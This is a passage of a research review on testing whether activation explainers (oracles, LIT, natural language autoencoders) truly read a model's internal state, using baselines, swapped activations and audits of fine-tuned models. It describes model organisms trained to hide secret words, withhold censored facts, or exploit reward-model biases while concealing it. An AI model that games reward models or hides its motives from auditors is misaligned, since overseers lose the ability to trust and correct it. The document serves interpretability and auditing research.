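A text-only baseline is more informative if the text doesn't settle the answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to write such questions by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a piece of the target's reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This makes answering from the text alone less likely but doesn't rule it out, since Sonnet judges what counts as hard and a good reader can sometimes guess where an argument is going.

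In one of their evaluation tasks, the explainer has to say why Qwen3-8B is about to backtrack, that is, abandon a line of reasoning and try another. The original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens it averaged 2.10, which was better than an ordinary Qwen3-8B given the full text. This result favours the activations over the text, unlike the fact-extraction results.

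Some of the oracle's advantage may come from its training on about a million examples, since the text-only Qwen had no special training in answering questions about a model's reasoning. A fairer baseline would be a model trained on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Li and colleagues trained such a model for their inversion experiment, and it averaged 54% on the rebuilt snippets, 10 points below the untrained Llama. So training on the explainer's questions does not always improve a text-only baseline, but only a test would show its effect on the backtracking task.

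Scoring an explainer only on its stated answers can also make it look worse than it is. Bauer and colleagues report that oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to any yes/no question. When they asked whether a piece of reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance. But its scores for "Yes" and "No" did contain a usable signal. When they paired a sycophantic case with an honest one, the oracle scored "Yes" higher relative to "No" for the sycophantic case in 83% of pairs.

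### People who don't exist

Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of biographical facts about 72 fictional people, to separate the target's knowledge from common knowledge. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. Language models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and Li and colleagues trained the target, but not the explainers, on these texts. At test time, the target's input is only "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the explainer has to supply the facts about that person.

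PersonaQA comes in three versions, which close off successive ways to be right without reading the target:

| Version | Example | Ways to be right without reading the target |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | Infer the facts from the name; guess a common answer |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | Guess a common answer |
| Invented | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | None, because the answers are made-up words |

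The results on Llama were:

| Version | Country: text only / Patchscopes / LIT (%) | Average of six facts: text only / Patchscopes / LIT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 36 / 17 / 72 | 15 / 23 / 33 |
| Shuffled | 2 / 9 / 3 | 1 / 12 / 4 |
| Invented | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

On the correlated version, LIT named the right country twice as often as the text-only baseline. On Ministral, LIT scored 100% and the baseline 3%. This gap would usually count as evidence of privileged information, but most of Ministral's text-only answers were refusals or chat that ran past the 20-token limit. When Li and colleagues shuffled the facts, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3% on Llama and 1% on Ministral. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore not enough to show privileged information if the baseline loses marks for refusing or running too long.

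Patchscopes seemed to still work somewhat on the shuffled version, scoring 24% on sports and 27% on board games. Li and colleagues suspected that its many attempts helped, because there are few popular sports to guess from. They had an ordinary Llama answer each question as many times as Patchscopes does, without any activations, and counted a success if any answer was right. Llama scored 19% on both sports and board games.

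They also compared LIT's answers about the shuffled target with the original facts. The countries LIT gave matched the original list 94% of the time and the list the target had learned 3% of the time. For example, LIT still answered "Pakistan" for Mohammad Aziz when the target had learned that he was French. LIT's answers therefore depended on the name rather than on what the target had learned. This is the same kind of test as retraining a target to associate Ingrid Halvorsen with Denmark.

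"Pakistan" may have come from LIT's own weights, as Li and colleagues conclude, or from a real trace in the target's activation. The target began as an ordinary Llama, which associates the name with Pakistan, and further training may have added France without erasing that association. Either way, LIT missed the fact that distinguished this target from other Llamas, which is the fact an auditor would be looking for.

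### What a score of zero means

Both explainers scored zero on every fact in the invented version. One explanation is that they can't recover a fact the target has learned unless they have learned it too. But the activations may not have contained the facts, or the explainers may have been unable to produce an unfamiliar word like "Veloria".

Li and colleagues confirmed that the facts were in the target's weights. When they gave it openings such as "Gravos Brixuna is from", it completed 86% of the countries and 92% of the kinds of music correctly, but only 50% of the board games. An untrained Llama got none. But the explainers worked from activations on "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which does not particularly call for the target to retrieve a country. They also used only the first 15 of the target's 32 layers, so they would have missed anything it retrieved in later layers.

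A linear probe can give a rough idea of what the activations held. The original version had too few examples of each answer to train a probe, so Li and colleagues invented a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. They trained the target model on all 200 people, then trained the probe on the model's activations at the end of "My name is …" for 160 of them and tested it on the other 40.

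They also ran two experiments with an explainer that had learned part of the invented world. In the first, they tested it on people that only the target had learned about. In the second, they used an ordinary Llama as the target and tested the explainer on people that only the explainer had learned about.

| Fact | Target's own recall (%) | Probe (%) | LIT, target knows the facts (%) | LIT, target knows none of them (%) |
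|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 20 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Food | 91 | 38 | 25 | 45 |
| Drink | 78 | 30 | 33 | 28 |
| Music | 79 | 20 | 23 | 23 |
| Sport | 97 | 25 | 15 | 26 |
| Board game | 79 | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Average | 74 | 25 | 24 | 27 |

The target could name nearly everyone's sport, but the linear probe identified only a quarter of them from the activation at that layer and position. Guessing among ten equally common answers would give 10%, so the activation probably held a weak trace of the facts. (With 40 test people, each person changes the probe's score by 2.5 percentage points.) If the same holds for the original invented version, the zeros are weaker evidence about the explainers than they seem, because the activations may have held little for them to read.

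In the last column, LIT averaged 27% when the target had no facts about these people, slightly more than when the target knew them. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful explainer should have scored zero here. That is a little strict, since an explainer that knows the ten possible answers will sometimes guess right. But whether LIT was guessing or remembering, it presented information that the target could not have supplied as a description of the target. The comparison also makes it hard to attribute the 24% in the neighbouring column to reading.

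### Activation oracles on PersonaQA

Karvonen and colleagues replied to this work in their paper on activation oracles. The original PersonaQA data were not public, so they built their own shuffled version, with 100 people and 500 texts about each. They trained each oracle on the ordinary version of a model and then applied it, without further training, to a copy that had learned the fictional biographies. The target model's input was again only "My name is" and the name.

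On the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference there. Karvonen and colleagues note that many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people. An explainer that always gave one such answer would be right 3% to 5% of the time, about as often as the open models were without oracle training.

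The oracles had learned nothing about these people, and the shuffling had removed the link between names and facts. Unless a few answers were much more common than the rest, the oracles must have got some information from the target's activations to score 14% or 35%. These scores are therefore better evidence of reading than a score of 64% on a task that a text-only model does equally well. But the oracles were still wrong about most of the facts, and a reader could not tell from their fluent answers which ones were wrong.

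It's unclear how much better an oracle could have done. Karvonen and colleagues had too few people per answer to train a probe, so they point to the 25% that Li and colleagues' probes averaged on a related set. An oracle might exceed that, since those probes used one activation and the oracles used activations from the whole sentence. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the targets were right more than 80% of the time on open questions about the fictional people but close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. If a model can state a fact in one form but not another, the fact may not be clearly detectable in its activations when it merely reads a name.

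### Facts that a model knows and won't state

PersonaQA works because the explainer has not learned the target's facts. When the facts are real, both models usually know them. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give false answers on topics censored in China but sometimes answer correctly, and that training them on unrelated examples of honesty made them more truthful.

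Some of the same researchers then tried activation oracles on three of these topics: the persecution of Falun Gong, the Tiananmen Square protests and the detention of Uyghurs. Ideally, an oracle for Qwen3 would report what the target was withholding. But the oracle is a retrained Qwen3, so if it describes the target as concealing reports of organ harvesting, that information may come from the oracle's own knowledge rather than the target's activations.

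The researchers compared the oracle with an ordinary Qwen3 that received the transcript but no activations. The two did about equally well on most prompts, but on Falun Gong and the Uyghurs the ordinary model gave more detail about what the target was suppressing. When the researchers ran the oracle without activations, it sometimes revealed more about Falun Gong and Tiananmen than it did with activations.

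Their explanation is that training a model to answer questions about system prompts and hidden information also weakens its censorship, much as training on honesty does. In that case the oracle's answers are true and may be useful to an investigator, but they come from the oracle's own knowledge. The activations came from a model in the middle of a censored answer, so they may even have made the oracle reveal less, though nobody has tested this. Three topics are too few to estimate how often the effect occurs, but they show that an oracle can appear to extract a secret from activations when it could have given the same answer without them.

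### Explainers for a different model family

Using an unrelated model as the explainer would remove one source of confusion. When the target and the explainer share most of their weights, the explainer can finish the target's computation from a late-layer activation. Li and colleagues saw signs of this. They described a fictional person to a target trained on the shuffled facts, ended the prompt with "Their name is", and patched the activation into a model trained on the correlated facts. That model never produced the correct full name, but it produced part of the name 14% of the time when the activation came from the last two layers, probably because the target was already about to output the first name.

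Using an explainer from a different model family would make it easier to find facts that one model knows and the other doesn't. The two would still share some knowledge of the world, since most large models know that paella is Spanish.

Li and colleagues' own attempts at this mostly failed. They trained Ministral with LIT to read Llama's activations, and its accuracy on the six fact-extraction tasks ranged from 0% to 20%, compared with 41% to 84% for Llama reading its own activations. Given activations from a snippet about paella in the Balearic Islands, Ministral answered that the dish came from Japan. But it usually got the general topic right on questions like those in its training data. Li and colleagues say their training may have been inadequate, and they don't take the failure as proof that the task is impossible.

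*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a method that works much better. Where Li and colleagues trained the explainer to take in another model's activations directly, this method adds an adapter, a small network that converts one activation from the target into 64 vectors that the explainer can process like words. Training has two stages:

1. The explainer's weights stay fixed while the adapter learns to make it reproduce the target's input text, from a collection of about 469,000 short passages.
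2. The adapter and a small set of added weights in the explainer train together on about 951,000 questions and answers about such passages.

With this training, Qwen3-4B could describe activations from Llama, Gemma and Yi models. Its answers about Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.369 on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. Llama's answers about its own activations scored 0.379, and untrained Patchscopes scored −0.147. Of the four cross-family pairings, Qwen3-4B scored highest on Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size.

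The paper also tests whether the answers depend on the activations. The explainer did poorly without the adapter's output, with output from a random adapter, and after training on activations paired with the wrong texts. When the trained explainer ran without activations, it still did fairly well on classification questions, so it had learned what answers to such questions usually look like. It did much worse on specific facts and summaries, which required the activations.

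The answers depended on the activation, but they were often inaccurate. Two language models judged 50 sampled answers to factual questions, and found the topic at least partly right in 64% to 70% of them but the details in 24% to 30%. One passage reported that Syria was withdrawing security forces from parts of Lebanon. The explainer described Lebanese forces moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians. It presumably got Lebanon and the security forces from the activation, but not the refugee camp.

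These results show that an explainer from one model family can extract recognizable content from another family's activations. They don't show that it learns anything about the target that it couldn't learn from the input text, because every question in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* is about that text and the first stage of training is text inversion. Li and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which is to collect inputs on which the target and the explainer give different answers and check whether the explainer switches to the target's answer when given the target's activations. Models with different training cutoffs would disagree in this way without the need for fictional people.

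## Does the description change when the activations change but the text does not?

In a matched-text test, the tokens stay the same and only the target model's internal state differs. An explainer that only recovers the tokens has no basis for changing its answer, so if the answer changes to fit the new state, the explainer must have used something else in the activations. LIT failed one form of this test when it answered "Pakistan" for a target that had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French.

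Researchers can change the target model's activations by editing earlier text, by adding a vector to the activations, or by running the same text through a differently trained model. Editing earlier text is a weaker test because attention carries information about the edited words forward, so the explainer may recover those words from activations at later tokens and base its description on them. The other two methods rule this out because the input text stays the same.

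### Changing the earlier text

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran many of the tests on activation oracles in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They used the oracle that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and took activations from layer 32 of 64.

For one test they wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one that left out a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete one gives only its floor area. From the model's reasoning they picked 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that contain no sign of whether the problem was complete. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

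| Problem | Fragment the oracle received | Oracle reported missing information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | From the model's own reasoning | 59 |
| Incomplete | From the model's own reasoning | 78 |
| Incomplete | Copied word for word from the complete version | 57 |

In the matched comparison, between the complete problem and the incomplete problem with copied words, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly named the missing fact. When the problem was incomplete, replacing the model's own words with copied ones lowered the rate by 21 points, so the wording of the fragment seems to have mattered more than whether the problem was complete.

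One change in 54 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and some fragments came from the same pair of problems. A larger uncertainty is whether the difference was present in the activations the explainer received, at that layer and those tokens. A null result counts against the explainer only if it was. A model in the middle of "That means we only need to" may not represent that a width is missing, even if the missing width confuses it a few sentences later. One could check by training a probe on the same activations, testing it on new problems, and comparing it with a probe trained on random labels. Jakkli and colleagues did not report such a probe for this test.

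Vague answers also make it hard to tell whether the oracle's description depends on the activations. In 77 checks on 33 pieces of reasoning, Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the oracle's responses to be vague or generic. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any maths problem, so an oracle can repeat it however much the activations change. More specific answers were often wrong. When the target model was working out how many ice cubes remained in a frying pan, the oracle described uncertainty about the number of fish in a pond.

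A second experiment edited the model's reasoning just before it changed course. Jakkli and colleagues started with cases in which the oracle had correctly explained why the model was about to backtrack. They then rewrote the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason, but kept the tokens that the oracle received, such as ". Wait,". Many edits failed because the model stopped backtracking or did so for an unrelated reason, which left 15 usable cases:

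| Oracle's answer after the edit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Changed to the new reason | 8 |
| Stayed the same | 5 |
| Changed to a wrong reason | 2 |

In one case, the model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. Its original reasoning used the identity (a − b)(a + b) = a² − b², and the oracle described the model as exploring algebraic identities. After the researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit, the oracle described uncertainty about the result "beyond the last digit". But the sentence just before "Wait" already stated that the check covered only the units digit. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the probed tokens.

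The oracle's answer changed in 10 of the 15 cases, which is decent evidence that it used the activations, because ". Wait," contains nothing about algebra or digits. But it may have recovered only the neighbouring text from them. The model often backtracks because of what it has just written, so an oracle that read the actual reason might use the same keyword as one that recovered only nearby text, which makes the two hard to distinguish. A sharper test would change something far back and keep the last few sentences identical. The swimming pool test comes closer to this, and there the oracle almost never changed its answer. Both results fit an oracle that mainly recovers nearby words, as its training on neighbouring tokens would encourage. Bauer and colleagues have since included a test with identical tokens from different contexts in their benchmark for oracles.

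### Arithmetic, sycophancy and backtracking

Jakkli and colleagues also gave Qwen arithmetic problems and made it answer without written reasoning. Before it answered, they asked the oracle what number Qwen would give. In one version, the oracle received only activations from the formatting tokens that open Qwen's reply. Those tokens are the same for every problem.

| Correct answer | "About to produce a number?" | "Planning to answer?" |
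|---|---|---|
| −8369 | the number 10 | value of 12 |
| 909 | the number 10 | value of 12 |
| 2408 | the number 10 | value of 123456789 |
| 138 | the number 10 | not given |

The oracle kept giving the same numbers, even for 1 + 1. Answers that don't change with the problem can't be describing the target's state, so these are clear confabulations. They are weaker evidence that the oracle missed information in the activations. Halfway through its layers, the target may not yet have a readable answer to a problem with several nested operations, though this explanation is less convincing for 1 + 1. The correct number might also have ranked just below the oracle's top answer, which Jakkli and colleagues say they did not rigorously test.

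The sycophancy experiment, which used the Scruples dataset of everyday moral disputes, did include a probe. Jakkli and colleagues found about 200 prompts on which Qwen reliably switched its verdict from A to B when the user hinted at a preference. They describe a test set of 10 prompts with the hint and 10 without. With the hint, the model's reasoning defended B and did not mention the user's preference. They scored the oracle by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen sycophantic case above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5.

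The oracle scored 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply. It showed little signal at most other positions, and it scored 0.55 when asked which verdict the model was about to give. With so few prompts, neither score is clearly different from chance.

The probe's score of 0.77 on the same activations is weak evidence that the oracle missed a signal, because Jakkli and colleagues scored the probe on the examples it had trained on, and they acknowledge that it may have memorized them. Bauer and colleagues, who also used Scruples but with the smaller Qwen3-8B, provide better evidence that a signal exists, since the oracle ranked 83% of pairs correctly. They blame the near-chance results on the oracle's tendency to answer "No". That tendency would not lower an AUC calculated from the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No", but it could lower one calculated from its final answers.

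The largest experiment covered 2,300 points at which Qwen backtracked or changed its approach during arithmetic. Jakkli and colleagues chose points where the reason was not obvious from the preceding text. In one case, Qwen had just written "-4006." and was about to verify its last step. The oracle received activations from a few tokens around each point and had to describe what Qwen was missing, uncertain about or considering. About 230 of its answers, or 10%, were both correct and specific. They then removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, which left about 100, or roughly 5% of the total.

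More than half of the oracle's correct answers could therefore be reached without activations. The remaining 100 are more informative, but some may be lucky guesses, because backtracking in arithmetic has a few common causes, such as doubt about the last step. In a separate comparison, a language model given only the probed tokens answered 0 of 181 cases correctly, and one also given the original problem answered 51 correctly. Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle beat both. But if the 181 were cases that the oracle had already answered correctly, the other two models had little chance of outscoring it.

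The success rate may also be low because the oracle was given activations from too few tokens. Bauer and colleagues got better explanations of backtracking when they supplied activations from more tokens.

### What the oracle did detect

The oracle did better when it could choose from a list. For backtracking tokens, Jakkli and colleagues gave it four possible descriptions of what the model was doing, such as being torn between two results or checking one it already trusted. It chose correctly 66% of the time, while a language model that saw only the same tokens, such as ". Wait", did so 47% of the time. There were only 15 questions, so the gap amounts to about three answers. The language model also scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that the wording of the options hinted at some of the answers.

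The evidence is clearer for predicting neighbouring tokens in the model's reasoning. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of predicted tokens that were correct with the share of actual neighbouring tokens that were predicted.

| Task | Oracle | Language model with the same tokens but no activations |
|---|---|---|
| Next tokens | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Previous tokens | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The oracle more than doubled the baseline's score on the previous tokens, so it was getting information from the activations that wasn't in the probed tokens. But that information was about earlier text, which the oracle had been trained to recover.

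Jakkli and colleagues steered the target by adding a vector for the concept "pirate" to its activations at increasing strengths, then asked the target how its day was going. At a strength of 0.15, the reply was nearly identical to the unsteered one, and a language model that read it detected nothing unusual, but the oracle described the target as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea and the wonders of the ocean". By 0.5 the target was writing "Ahoy, matey!", and at 1.0 it produced only a string of fours.

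The describing model could not have got the idea of the sea by recovering the reply's text. The researchers added the difference to the activations, so it was certainly present, whereas its presence is uncertain in the swimming pool and arithmetic tests. However, the result comes from a single concept.

### Injected concepts and the choice of layer

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a larger version of this test on NLAs. They built vectors for 58 concepts by comparing the activations from contrasting passages, and then:

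1. They ran Qwen3-8B on 48 educational web documents.
2. At layer 12, they added a concept's vector to the activation at every token.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. They gave the resulting activations to the NLA, and Claude Sonnet judged whether each description referred to the concept.

The addition follows the formula

h′ = h + α · m · v

where h is the original activation, v is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, m is the median length of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. The document is the same with or without the injection, so text inversion can't reveal the concept.

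The NLA was trained only on activations from layer 24, but it mentioned the injected concept more reliably when given activations from layer 12 or 18. By layer 24, the target had processed the vector through twelve more layers, which may have weakened the concept or changed how it was encoded. An investigator who looked only at layer 24 could therefore miss a concept that was easy to read a few layers earlier. An NLA that received activations from layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive to injections, although Bazzani and Mossing point out that this is unsurprising when the injection is at layer 12.

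They suggest three reasons why an NLA might leave something out: the activations may not contain it, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the NLA may not yet have learned to report it. Detection of injected concepts kept improving through most of training, which fits the last explanation. Injected concepts are fairly easy to detect because, at the standard setting of α = 1, the added vector is as long as a typical activation. A suspicion or intention that arises naturally may contribute much less to the activation.

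NLAs can also describe vectors that no text produced. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations as in the analogy "king − man + woman", whose expected result is "queen". The NLAs' descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. These combined vectors have no original sentence to recover, though naming a word is much simpler than describing a train of thought.

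### The same text through different models

The strictest matched-text test keeps the conversation word for word and changes the model. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: book, flag, leaf, moon or wave. "Cooperative" copies learned to give hints without using the word, while "strict" copies learned to refuse attempts to extract it. For each type, they trained one copy only on the secret-word task and another on an equal mixture of that task and ordinary conversations.

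In this test, the user always asked for a hint about the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva supplied the assistant's reply themselves, using neutral sentences such as "I understand." They gave the layer-18 activations from the reply to an oracle trained only on the original Qwen and asked it for the secret word. The table shows how often the oracle's answer contained the correct word.

| Secret word | Cooperative, mixed training (%) | Cooperative, secret only (%) | Strict, mixed training (%) | Strict, secret only (%) |
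|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 96 | 98 | 13 | 9 |
| Flag | 89 | 63 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaf | 76 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Moon | 94 | 85 | 4 | 0 |
| Wave | 64 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle passed this test for the cooperative models. The conversations were the same for every secret, so the oracle could not have identified the word through text inversion or knowledge of the world. A favourite guess can't explain the results either, since an oracle that always guessed "moon" would score zero on the other four words. LIT failed to detect this kind of change in the target with Mohammad Aziz. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) found the same pattern with NLAs, which named a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

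The results for the strict models are harder to interpret. A linear probe identified the secret word with 100% accuracy from the same kind of activations, so the oracle seems to have missed information they contained. But the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same 20 retrained models, so it could have learned to recognize each model by some quirk and memorized that model's word, much as Hewitt and Liang's probes memorized random tags. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this. They also report that probes trained on one type of model often worked on others, which suggests that the activations contained information about the word itself, though not necessarily in a form an oracle could put into words.

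The oracle's probabilities show more than its answers do. For the strict "leaf" model with secret-only training, the oracle never answered "leaf", but the word's median rank among about 152,000 possible tokens was 230 in the hint conversation, compared with 2,513 when the target was answering unrelated questions. The other four words also ranked higher in the hint conversation. The text differs between those two situations, so some of the gain may come from the conversation itself. Still, counting only the oracle's final answers could hide a weak dependence on the activations.

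### Zeroed, random and swapped activations

Simpler controls keep the question and replace the activations. They measure how often the explainer would have given the same answer anyway.

The most basic control removes the activation. Karvonen and colleagues' insertion formula divides an activation by its own length, so it is undefined for a vector of zeros. In practice, the experimenter can instead insert nothing and leave the placeholder's own vector in place. An explainer has usually not been trained on such an input and may respond unexpectedly. For example, one oracle sometimes revealed more about censored topics without activations than with them, so its score under this control is not a simple lower limit.

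The formula gives a random vector in the placeholder the same strength as a real activation, but its direction may be nothing like those of the activations the explainer trained on. If the explainer then produces nonsense, this shows only that it doesn't give the same answer for every input.

Swapping in a real activation from another text is a better control, because the input is of a familiar kind but carries the wrong content. The useful quantity resembles selectivity:

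gain from the activations = accuracy with the right activations − accuracy with swapped activations

Suppose an explainer correctly names the home countries of 60% of people, and still names the original person's country 40% of the time when it receives someone else's activations. Then only 20 points of its accuracy depend on receiving the right activations. A similar swap would show how many of the 100 backtracking explanations were lucky guesses.

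Few studies run these controls systematically. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* tested missing and random inputs, as well as an explainer trained on mismatched activations. Bersia and Gaintseva used activations from unrelated requests, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and found that the oracle named the secret word 0% of the time. They take this as a sign that the oracle doesn't invent the word. But the probe was still at least 98% accurate on these activations. If it was detecting the word rather than a quirk of each model, then the word was represented in the activations and the oracle missed it. For a method that ranks a list of concepts, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes swapping the activation while keeping the list fixed, to check whether the ranking changes.

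A swap is a harder test when the replacement comes from a similar text. Swapping in an activation from an unrelated text, such as a cookery page, will expose an explainer that ignores its input, but not one that reads only the general topic. Lek, Xia and colleagues swapped NLA descriptions between closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and had a language model answer questions from them (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). After a few hundred training updates, the right description typically made the correct answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the swapped one did, so the descriptions carried details beyond the general topic.

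Bauer and colleagues used a swap test as part of the reward for further training, with mixed results. Such a reward also needs an accuracy check, because an explainer could score well by producing a different false description for each activation.

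## Can explainers reveal what a fine-tuned model hides or cannot say?

Fine-tuning, or further training, can add a fact to a model's weights that no prompt mentions. An explainer trained only on the original model was not trained on that fact. If it names the fact when given the fine-tuned model's activations, the answer can't have come from text inversion or general knowledge. Researchers have therefore built model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden property, and tested whether explainers can find it.

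### Planted secrets

In the game Taboo, a player helps others guess a word without saying it. In 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open Google model, to play it, each with its own secret word, such as "gold" or "moon". Karvonen and colleagues prompted these models to reveal their words, but the models deflected. They then passed the activations from each prompt to an oracle trained only on the original Gemma, and asked it for the word.

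The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model, which used the logit lens. An oracle that gave the same answer for all 20 models would score at most about 5%, so this one must have got some information from the activations.

Two other planted secrets provide weaker evidence. In one, Llama-3.3-70B follows an instruction written in base64, a text encoding, without mentioning it. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. But the instruction is in the prompt, so anyone who can decode base64 could read it without using activations. In the other, each model acts as if the user is male or female while denying that it knows. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the results are sensitive to training choices. An oracle trained only on questions about system prompts scored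 91% with its best learning rate and 65% with the next best.

Karvonen and colleagues also compared the oracles with methods that need no activations. The best of these prompted the secret-keeping model to continue a user message that began "The secret is...". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks but did worse on the third. Under Li and colleagues' definition, anything an investigator can get by prompting is not privileged information.

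NLAs can find secret words without being asked about them. Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs made for four open models, unchanged, to copies of those models that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". When the copies were given prompts such as "What is the secret word in this text?", each NLA named a copy's own word far more often than another copy's word. At the same token of that prompt, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described moon trivia for one copy, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third.

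The secret word appeared in the text of only 3 of the 384 transcripts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the NLA named it at 21% of positions in the user's message, before the target had written anything, and at 15% of positions in the reply. So the NLA wasn't relying only on clues in the target's answer.

Even the successful descriptions contained false claims. The NLA described a list of trivia and an "educational/quiz format", but the prompt had neither. The secret word was grounded, but much of the sentence around it was confabulated, and a reader couldn't tell which was which from the description alone.

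### Subtracting the original model

An auditor who has both the original model and the fine-tuned copy can run the same prompt through each and subtract:

Δ = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

The subtraction should remove most of what the two models share, including much of the information about the prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave these differences to NLAs trained only on ordinary activations. They used 20 Taboo copies of each of four models, with prompts that never mentioned a secret. For most copies, the NLA named the hidden word at some position.

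They then counted how often the descriptions of each model mentioned the *other* models' words. Most words rarely appeared for the wrong model, but "book" often did, and "song" did to a lesser extent. On Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in at least one of the four descriptions sampled for each difference in 40% of the results for models that were hiding something else. The high score for the model whose secret was "book" is therefore poor evidence of reading.

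More training on differences made the NLA better at this task. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the Qwen NLA for naming the secrets of six models, then tested it on seven others. It named the right word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. Wrong secret words mostly stayed below 2%, so the improvement did not come just from naming more nouns. The main exception was "snow", which the NLA began to mention for several of the wrong models, in up to 12.6% of descriptions. On Gemma-3-12B the gain was much smaller, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

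The secret word was easiest to recover from tokens before the user's message, such as those in the system prompt. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the difference at those positions is the same whatever the user writes. This suggests that the NLAs were detecting a permanent change left by fine-tuning rather than a thought prompted by the conversation. This is convenient for auditors because they don't need a special prompt, but it doesn't show that an explainer can follow what a model is considering from one moment to the next.

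An explainer also stops working if its target changes too much. Most of the lightly fine-tuned copies caused few problems, but the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

### Models trained to give bad advice

A secret word is a simple thing to hide. Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on models fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They mixed ordinary conversations into the training data, so most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

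The oracle received the differences between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on harmless prompts, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent, itself a language model, read the oracle's answers and wrote a hypothesis about what the fine-tuning had done. A grader scored the hypothesis out of 5. A score of 2 meant the agent had identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. Higher scores required it to notice that something was wrong with the fine-tuned model.

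The oracles and the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), an earlier method that combines Patchscopes with steering, both averaged about 2. Agents that could only talk to the models did slightly worse. The oracles had never trained on activation differences, so identifying the subject was a success, but on average they didn't reveal that the advice was bad.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, using an NLA and an oracle that they trained for the purpose. The last column shows results for an agent that could ask the models up to five questions but saw no activations.

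| Fine-tuned to give | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Agent without activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Reckless advice on extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that used activations beat the agent that didn't. The order among them is less certain, because the table covers only three fine-tuned models. The five audits of each model show how much the agent and grader vary, but not how the methods would do on other models.

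The NLA's descriptions tended to open with a label for the type of text, such as "Blog-style article tone", and to mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The labels recurred in nearly every description, and the agent treated them as the main finding. So a description can mislead its reader even when it contains the right information.

### An audit of a model with a hidden motive

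Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the most ambitious of these tests on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to have a hidden motive. The model had read invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases in its answers to users and to hide that it was doing so.

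An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to work out why the target model behaved oddly. It could always talk to the target, and each run gave it a different combination of three other tools: an NLA, a search engine for the target's training data, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation into a list of learned features. The agent succeeded if its report established that the target *knew* about these biases as a documented phenomenon, rather than just listing the odd behaviours.

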